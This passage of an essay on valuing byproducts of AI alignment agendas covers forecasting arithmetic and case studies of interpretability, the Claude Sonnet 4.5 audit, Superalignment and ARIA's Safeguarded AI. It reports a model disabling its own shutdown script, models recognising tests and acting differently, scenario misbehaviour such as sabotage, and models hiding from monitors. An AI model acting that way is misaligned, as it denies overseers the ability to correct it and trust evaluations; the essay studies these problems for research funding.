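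Every extra cause also requires guessing another probability, usefulness and leverage. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) analyses the same method, in which a forecaster estimates a quantity under each of several conditions and weights each estimate by the probability of its condition. Breaking an estimate down may never help, always help, or help only near some best number of conditions, depending on how the quality of the guesses changes as conditions are added.

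Longer lists can also distort the probabilities. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) finds that people who assign probabilities to a list of possibilities are biased towards giving each an equal share. With four causes on the list, an equal share for the very hard world is 25%. If the funder replaces it with three entries, for levels 8, 9 and 10 on Martin's scale, their equal shares add up to 50% without any new evidence about alignment. The funder can avoid this by first settling the probability of the very hard world, from the prior and the Bayes calculation, and only then dividing it among the levels.

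### Reporting the result

A funder who reports only that the detector is worth 0.2 points avoids the wrong average but still leaves out most of the information in the estimate. *Reading notes* records Savage's distinction between two forms of the flaw of averages. In the strong form, people get the average wrong, as a funder does by multiplying 0.4675 by 0.805. In the weak form, they use a single number and ignore the range of outcomes behind it.

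In a 2002 article, also called *The Flaw of Averages*, Savage uses a flood in North Dakota to show the danger of relying on a single number. In 1997 the US Weather Service forecast that the Red River would crest at 49 feet, and officials in Grand Forks planned around that figure. The river rose above 50 feet and broke through the dikes, forcing 50,000 people from their homes. Savage advises executives to ask for a distribution instead of a number.

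For a byproduct, the most useful distribution gives a value for each cause, with a range around it. The ranges below are invented, like the rest of the example, and come from varying the detector's usefulness while holding its leverage fixed.

| Failure cause | Probability | Value of the detector | Range | Usefulness behind the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-specific flaw | 40% | 0.30 | 0.20–0.40 | 0.4–0.8 |
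| Time ran out | 25% | 0.20 | 0.12–0.28 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Very hard, outcome open | 25% | 0.10 | 0–0.40 | 0–0.2 |
| Very hard, nearly lost | (same 25%) | 0.005 | 0–0.02 | 0–0.2 |
| Simpler methods sufficed | 10% | 0.045 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.8–1.0 |

The table shows that about 85% of the detector's value comes from cases where the cause of failure is an ordinary flaw or a lack of time. Someone funding alignment work mainly to prepare for a world where alignment is very hard would learn almost nothing from the figure of 0.2, but could learn from the table that the detector is a poor use of money for that purpose.

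The two readings of the very hard world need separate rows because the better choice between the detector and the researchers depends on which reading is right. Averaging them would hide this and give a leverage of 1.05, which nobody who holds either view believes.

If every usefulness is at the bottom of its range, the detector is worth 0.11 points. If every one is at the top and the outcome is still open, it is worth 0.34. These extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, but the errors may not be independent. A team that is too hopeful about its detector in one kind of world is probably too hopeful about it in the others. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that estimates made by multiplying are especially sensitive to errors in the same direction. If an adviser puts both usefulness and leverage 50% too high, the product is 125% too high.

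This also affects how a funder should combine several advisers' estimates. Suppose that for an agenda-specific flaw one adviser gives a usefulness of 0.9 and a leverage of 0.9, and another gives 0.3 and 0.1. Their averages are 0.6 and 0.5, as in the example, and the product is 0.30. If the funder multiplies each adviser's own numbers before averaging, the result is 0.42. Which method is better depends on why one adviser's numbers are both higher than the other's. If each adviser has a coherent picture of the world, the funder should multiply first, which keeps each adviser's two numbers together. If one adviser is just more optimistic than the other, the pattern reflects temperament, and averaging first removes part of the error.

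### Whether guesses deserve this much care

A funder could reasonably object that every input in the example is a guess. If the probability of a very hard world could be 10% or 50%, correcting the arithmetic may seem pointless.

The objection fails, at least if the outcome in a very hard world is still open, because the correction is not small compared with the uncertainty in the guesses. The table varies the probability of that world and keeps the other causes in the same proportion to one another.

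| Probability that alignment is very hard | Cause by cause | Averages multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.219 | 0.312 |
| 25% | 0.1995 | 0.376 |
| 50% | 0.166 | 0.395 |

Changing the probability of the very hard world fivefold moves the correct estimate by about 0.05 points. Multiplying the averages adds an error of between 0.09 and 0.23. It also makes the detector appear to gain value as that world becomes more likely, when the detector actually loses value because it hardly ever works there. These errors would remain even if every input were exactly right.

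The objection is stronger if the very hard world is nearly lost. The two methods then differ by only 0.02 points. Lowering the detector's usefulness from 0.6 to 0.5 after an agenda-specific flaw and from 0.5 to 0.4 after lost time would change the result by more than that. A funder who is sure the very hard world is nearly lost can multiply the averages without much harm.

There is also some evidence that breaking a guess into parts improves it. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, sometimes by giving a probability directly and sometimes by giving estimates under separate conditions, which the researchers then combined. The combined estimates were more accurate, and more consistent when the students answered again. The proposed explanation is that combining guesses cancels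 some of the random error and makes overconfident answers less common. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* gives a formula for the random error in a combined estimate. That error depends on the characteristics of the separate guesses, so breaking a guess into parts doesn't guarantee an improvement.

Breaking an estimate into parts and multiplying them together seems to help most where people know least. MacGregor's *Judgmental Decomposition* reanalyses two earlier studies of this method, which improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers, but not on six others. It also discusses a 1975 study that asked people for quantities such as the number of packs of Polaroid film Americans used in 1970. That study supported the idea that the method helps most when the person guessing feels very unsure, as people would when estimating a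 byproduct's value in a world with powerful AI.

Researchers could look up the right answers in these experiments, but nobody can look up how much a detector would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Grossi distinguishes risk, where the odds are known, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they aren't. A funder choosing between alignment agendas mostly faces uncertainty. The experiments make it plausible that the method reduces random error in guesses about such choices, but they can't show that the guesses are anywhere near the truth.

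A funder can get much of the method's benefit without exact numbers, though, by asking the team in which world its byproduct is most likely to work and in which world a working byproduct would matter most. If these are different worlds, the byproduct is probably worth less than its average record suggests, and if they are the same, it is probably worth more.

How much care to take should also depend on the decision. Multiplying the averages makes the detector team's whole agenda appear to be worth 0.86 points instead of 0.69. A funder whose next best use of the money is worth 0.3 points should support the team either way. If the alternative is worth 0.75, the mistake would lead the funder to support the team when the alternative is better.

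## Checking the method against agendas that fell short

The detector and the causes that might stop its team are hypothetical, but since 2024 researchers have dropped or changed the main goals of several real agendas. For each, as for the detector, a funder can ask what the goal was, why people gave it up, what they had left, and whether the reason for giving it up also weakens what was left. The attempt to reverse engineer neural networks completely is the most informative case, because the people who gave it up explained why and others argued with them in public.

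### The goal of complete understanding

Developers can read every number inside a neural network, including the parameters set during training and the activations computed for each prompt, but they don't know what most of the numbers mean. Mechanistic interpretability is the effort to find out, and its ambitious version aims at a complete account of how a network gets from input to output. With such an account, overseers could look inside a system for a plan to deceive them instead of relying on its behaviour.

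Neel Nanda runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, reports that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field's agenda was "probably dead", because he saw no way to complete it before competition pushed companies to deploy human-level systems. Nanda had moved from expecting a low chance of something enormous to expecting a high chance of something moderately important, so in effect he had started to value the agenda for its byproducts.

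In December 2025 his team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which it gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team was disappointed by its own and others' progress, and listed several obstacles. Networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons and overlaps with others, which researchers call superposition. Networks also repair themselves, so if a researcher switches off one component to see what it does, others take over some of its work and blur the result. And modern systems reason at length, hold long conversations and use tools, so an account of one step covers only a little of what led to an action. Some researchers build networks that are easier to read from the start, but the team saw no sign that this would become cheap enough for the most capable models.

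In the team's interpretation, a network has some readable structure, which explains the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, which also matter for its performance. Researchers had made good progress on the readable part but little on the rest. The team didn't claim that full understanding was impossible. It wanted research to be useful within about ten years, cared most about the next two to five, and called ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several".

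Even with a partial understanding, researchers had found that models plan ahead without stating the plan in their output, and that they represent whether they have information about a given person or place. They had also investigated why real models deceived people or resisted being shut down.

The shutdown case needed hardly any interpretability. A model working through maths problems sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after researchers asked it to allow the shutdown. Nanda told Wiblin he had worried the behaviour might be a real sign of danger. His team began by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested it thought a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task. When the researchers told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the maths, the resistance fell to zero.

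### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, the tool the field had invested in most, did worse than people hoped. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each entry stands for one concept a person could name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first it measured progress by how accurately a few entries could reproduce the original activations. Accuracy improved, but significant error remained, and nobody knew how much accuracy would be enough. The team later judged that it had learned little in the first six months.

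The team learned more by testing sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. One task was detecting a known concept, which researchers usually do with a probe, a simple classifier trained directly on activations. The team predicted that a probe built from the autoencoder's dictionary entries would cope better with unfamiliar data, but by and large it didn't. Sparse autoencoders were also poor at removing knowledge from a model ("unlearning"). They were better at discovery, and in one exercise they helped researchers find a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into a model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda said that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that they do worse than probes and steering (adding or subtracting a direction in the model's activations) when the researcher already knows the concept.

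If a funder had asked the team in early 2024 whether its byproduct worked, the team could have given an encouraging but nearly meaningless answer, because nobody can estimate a byproduct's usefulness until someone has specified what it is for.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Steering's best-known success came in a safety audit. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, such as one where it could delete evidence of its own misconduct. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in about 11% of them, and Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none. But in more than 80%, Sonnet 4.5's output included a remark that the scenario looked like a test.

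According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's researchers then looked for directions in the activations that might represent the model's awareness of being tested. They took ten from sparse autoencoders, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", and made four more from pairs of prompts. One of these four was the difference between the activations for a sentence announcing a fictional scenario and those for the same sentence announcing a real one. The researchers then pushed the model away from each of the 14 directions while it worked through the scenarios.

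All 14 directions made the model remark less often that it was being tested. Some also made it misbehave, though for most directions the rate was 0–5% of scenarios, and the highest was 8–9%. When the researchers instead pushed the model along ten random directions from the sparse autoencoder, it never misbehaved, so disturbing the model was probably not enough to cause the misbehavior.

Nanda's team treats this as a good example of what interpretability can do. People who knew how to work with a model's internals used a direction from a single pair of prompts to partly repair a test that had stopped measuring alignment. By the team's account, sparse autoencoders did not beat that simple method. They still had some use, since one of the two directions with the broadest effects in a later set of longer conversations came from a sparse autoencoder.

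Even under the strongest steering against test awareness, Sonnet 4.5 behaved better than Sonnet 4, which Anthropic took as a sign that much of the improvement was real. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour rate from zero to a few percent, while Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. On a set about financial crime, Sonnet 4.5's rate stayed at zero even with steering. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that some of the directions captured a little ethical behaviour as well as test awareness, in which case subtracting them would create misbehaviour. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the same model independently, could not rule out that test awareness partly explained the low rates of deception it found.

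The widely repeated figure of 8% is the result for the most effective of 14 directions, and picking the highest of 14 noisy results tends to exaggerate it. The random directions matched the strength of the sparse autoencoder directions, but not necessarily that of the directions from prompt pairs. The larger worry for a funder is an underestimate. Every direction reduced the model's remarks about tests, but many had little effect on its behaviour. A future model might stop mentioning tests under steering and still recognise them. Researchers who believed they had repaired the test would then mistake a score of zero for a clean result.

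### The case for carrying on

Days after the DeepMind announcement, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) as a personal view. He thinks people have given up on the goal too early. He compares using simple tools to printing a few values from a program and guessing what went wrong, whereas full understanding would be like using a debugger, which can expose several false assumptions at once. He also expects future systems to look very different from today's, and understanding why a safety method works makes it easier to predict when it will stop working.

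Gao answers the complaint about slow progress with an example. In 2022, researchers traced a simple language behaviour to a circuit, the parts of a network that carry it out. The circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out another large part of the network. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because his group trained new models in which most connections are absent. He hopes to get a fully readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first small language model from 2018, and then apply the lessons to GPT-2. He accepts that full understanding might be impossible, and that every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest measures of success.

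A reply to Gao made a stronger case for ambition. Most simple safety tools find a signal of bad behaviour, and training a model against that signal teaches it to hide, as Wentworth's error dashboard taught the software developers to do. AI developers can slow this process, for example by using the signal only to choose between training methods, but there is still a limit to how well simple tools can work. Full understanding might have a much higher limit, because developers could find the root of a fault and correct it there. Another reader thought the problem was worse, since a capable system might encrypt its thoughts and leave nothing to detect.

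Critics answered that the ambitious goal has limits too. To be certain that a system isn't hiding something, a person has to show that no structure anywhere in it would overturn the conclusion, which requires taking in more detail than any person can. Someone who settles for a good but incomplete argument has more or less adopted the pragmatic position. The critic who made this point still wanted ambitious work in the field's portfolio, as did Nanda's team. They disagree about how much, and neither side has shown that its tools would work on a model that has learned to hide things.

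Both sides also appeal to biology. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people designed and built them, and that nobody tells biologists to give up. Nanda calls his field the biology of AI, but he concludes from the comparison that people can learn a great deal about something too complex to understand fully.

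Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to the reasoning behind the change of course. In his comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he argued that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be used, and that Newton could not have planned his work around its effects within ten years. Ngo thinks reducing risk through many practical improvements depends on luck. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that most progress in the world happens that way. He also argued that if the chance of a good outcome is neither very low nor very high, many ordinary improvements should help, so someone who thinks they are nearly useless ought to be very pessimistic. Ngo, however, puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%.

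Shah described one way to hold both views, although he doubted anyone did. Someone could believe there is a 70% chance that things are almost certain to go well and a 30% chance that they are almost certain to go badly. If "almost certain" means 99%, then p(1 − p), which determines the leverage of a small improvement, is about 0.01 in both cases. A funder who used the average chance of a good outcome, about 70%, would get 0.21 and overestimate the leverage of every byproduct by a factor of about 20.

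### Results from 2026

Research since the announcement has improved the reputation of sparse autoencoders a little. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a new way of labelling dictionary entries made sparse autoencoders as good at steering as a strong competing method that lightly fine-tunes the model. Part of the earlier disappointment therefore came from a labelling problem that researchers could fix. Detection has been harder to improve. The new design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) clearly beat older ones on one benchmark but did only marginally better on a broader collection of 113 datasets, in line with a negative result from 2025.

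Steering has also had closer scrutiny. *SteerCheck* (2026) is a protocol for testing whether a steering effect comes from the intended concept. It requires researchers to fix the steering strength on neutral prompts, so that the real direction and the comparison directions disturb the model equally. Researchers also plant directions that resemble the real one to a known degree and report how strong the resemblance must be before their test detects it. Anthropic had tuned steering strengths case by case in its audit, and said at the time that the field needed more systematic methods.

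Meanwhile the problem that steering was supposed to fix has grown. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 remarks on being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its activations largely separate tests from real use. The effect on its behaviour has so far been modest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model talked about being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Among open-weight models, larger ones recognise tests better.

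This pattern is only weak evidence of a very hard world, because models would probably learn to recognise tests in easier worlds too. If the pattern would appear in 95% of very hard worlds and 80% of others, seeing it raises the probability of a very hard world from 24% to 27%.

### Which cause fits

The interpretability agenda has at least three plausible explanations for its shortfall, and the value of what it left depends on which is right.

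One cause of failure is a flaw in the idea. If a large part of every network is a mass of small rules with no simple description, no amount of effort would produce an account a person could use. This cause is mostly specific to the agenda. Probes and steering need only the readable part of a network, so they keep working. Sparse autoencoders are affected more, because they were supposed to describe everything and their remaining error may be that mass of small rules.

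Another cause of failure is lack of time. Nanda's remarks to Wiblin and the team's ten-year limit both suggest this, and Gao's plan to understand one small model after another makes sense only if there are years left to do it. Lack of time also moderately reduces the value of the byproducts, since researchers must keep adapting simple tools to new models, which takes time too.

The most worrying explanation is that powerful systems will hide what they are doing from any tool that looks inside them, which would defeat probes and steering as well as full understanding. Nobody has evidence that this is why the agenda fell short. The first two explanations are enough to account for its record, because superposition and self-repair are obstacles even in ordinary networks that aren't hiding anything. But the record can't rule out concealment in stronger systems.

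Simpler methods were enough for particular tasks, such as explaining the shutdown case. Nobody has yet been able to test whether they can keep powerful systems honest.

The table compares two byproducts of the agenda, steering tools and trained researchers. It uses the detector's leverage for each cause, which assumes that either byproduct would help as much as a working detector. The usefulness figures are invented.

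| Reading of the shortfall | Steering tools: u | Value | Trained researchers: u | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks have no complete readable account | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Time ran out | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Alignment very hard, outcome still open | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Alignment very hard, nearly lost | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

If the first two readings are equally likely and the outcome in a very hard world is still open, steering tools are the more valuable byproduct as long as the very hard reading has a probability below about 26%. At the running example's 25%, they are worth only slightly more than the other byproduct, 0.256 points compared with 0.251. The tools have done better in published tests, but those tests were run under the conditions in the first two rows.

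Some evidence suggests that the researchers' skills transfer. Nanda's team went from studying sparse autoencoders to investigating shutdown resistance and reading transcripts from Gemini's training, and the team argues that careful hypothesis testing is one of the main things interpretability researchers can offer other projects.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to solve superintelligence alignment within four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after the two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. The cause was organisational, so the team's failure to reach its goal is almost no evidence of how hard alignment is.

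The team's best-known byproduct was weak-to-strong generalisation, one of the techniques that Dung and Mai rated. Other researchers can still use the method after the team's collapse, but its five failure modes remain. A funder shouldn't raise its estimated usefulness in a very hard world just because the team failed for a reason that doesn't count against the method. People were a byproduct too, since Leike took his experience to Anthropic.

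### Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) changed course partway through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in 2024. The original technical aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The political aim was to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks proofs of safety before it lets an AI act.

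In 2025 ARIA invited applications for a single £18 million grant to develop the machine learning side of the plan, then cancelled the competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that the leading models had improved faster than he expected. He thought that most of the abilities the grant was supposed to produce would soon exist anyway, and that more likely than not no applicant would have won. The money went into the programme's tools for writing and checking proofs.

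ARIA also dropped the next round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids. It had hoped to demonstrate a restricted way of using AI that would be much safer than an open chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who took over as director, also wrote in her May 2026 *Safeguarded AI* thesis that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would work on making society more resilient instead.

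Whether this counts as a failure depends on which aim a funder had in mind. ARIA says it still believes in the vision as strongly as before. The programme has until the end of 2027 to deliver its tools, but it has given up the political aim, which would have done most to reduce the risk from powerful AI.

The toolkit seems to have survived both causes of failure. A power company can install a firewall with a mathematical proof of its security whether or not governments agree on gatekeepers. Faster AI progress even makes the toolkit more useful, because AI agents get better at writing proofs. Dalrymple also expects AI companies to use the toolkit in training, since a proof checker requires correctness in every case and is much harder for a model to cheat than a set of test cases.

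If alignment is very hard, the toolkit would probably hold up better than the detector, since a valid proof about a firewall holds even if whatever wrote it was dishonest. But people still have to state correctly what they want proved. Ammann wrote that as machines take over the proving, trust concentrates in those statements and the assumptions around them, so people must check them carefully. A system more capable than its overseers might propose a statement with a gap that nobody notices. The toolkit's leverage is also limited, because securing a power grid removes one way for a dangerous system to do harm but doesn't make the system safe.

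The political cause of failure can make people less likely to act on a byproduct that still works. If governments can't agree on a gatekeeper, they may not agree on a long halt either, which would reduce the effect of every byproduct that serves as a warning. The shared-condition test would miss this because it covers only whether a byproduct still works. A funder should also ask whether the cause of failure has removed the people who would have acted on the byproduct.

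### Limits of the evidence

All three agendas fell short before anyone had built a system too capable for people to check. A very hard world would have looked much like an easier one so far. The cases can therefore test how byproducts fare after an ordinary flaw, a shortage of time or a change of management, but they can't test the usefulness figure for a very hard world. People disagree about that figure most, and the detector's 0.05 and the steering tools' 0.1 remain guesses.

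The explanations come largely from the people who changed course. They know the work best, but they have reasons to prefer some causes to others. A team that has moved to new projects may find it easier to say the old goal was out of reach than to admit to poor choices. Nanda's team, however, did admit to serious tactical errors with sparse autoencoders. Critics who never supported the goal have the opposite bias.

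Byproducts still in use are also much easier to notice than abandoned ones. Suppose an agenda leaves ten tools, and two years later people use two of them. Papers and talks mention those two, and perhaps one failure that someone wrote up. A reader who counts only the tools mentioned would put the success rate at 67%, when it is 20%. Sparse autoencoders are an exception because the field had invested so much in them that their disappointing results were worth publishing.

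It is also hard to know which byproducts would not have existed without the agenda. According to the DeepMind team, the most effective steering direction in the Sonnet 4.5 audit came from subtracting one set of activations from another, which someone could have tried without years of work on reverse engineering. Nanda made this point when he contrasted that method with the field's ambitious work, which he thought had contributed nothing to the result. But his team believes that working with model internals is a skill that interpretability researchers built up over those years. If there was an even chance that somebody else would have found the method in time, the agenda deserves credit for only half the method's value.

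Funders could collect better evidence by asking every team to list its byproducts when a grant ends, including the unpromising ones, and to say what each one is meant to do. Two years later, someone outside the team could check whether each byproduct does that on the strongest models available.
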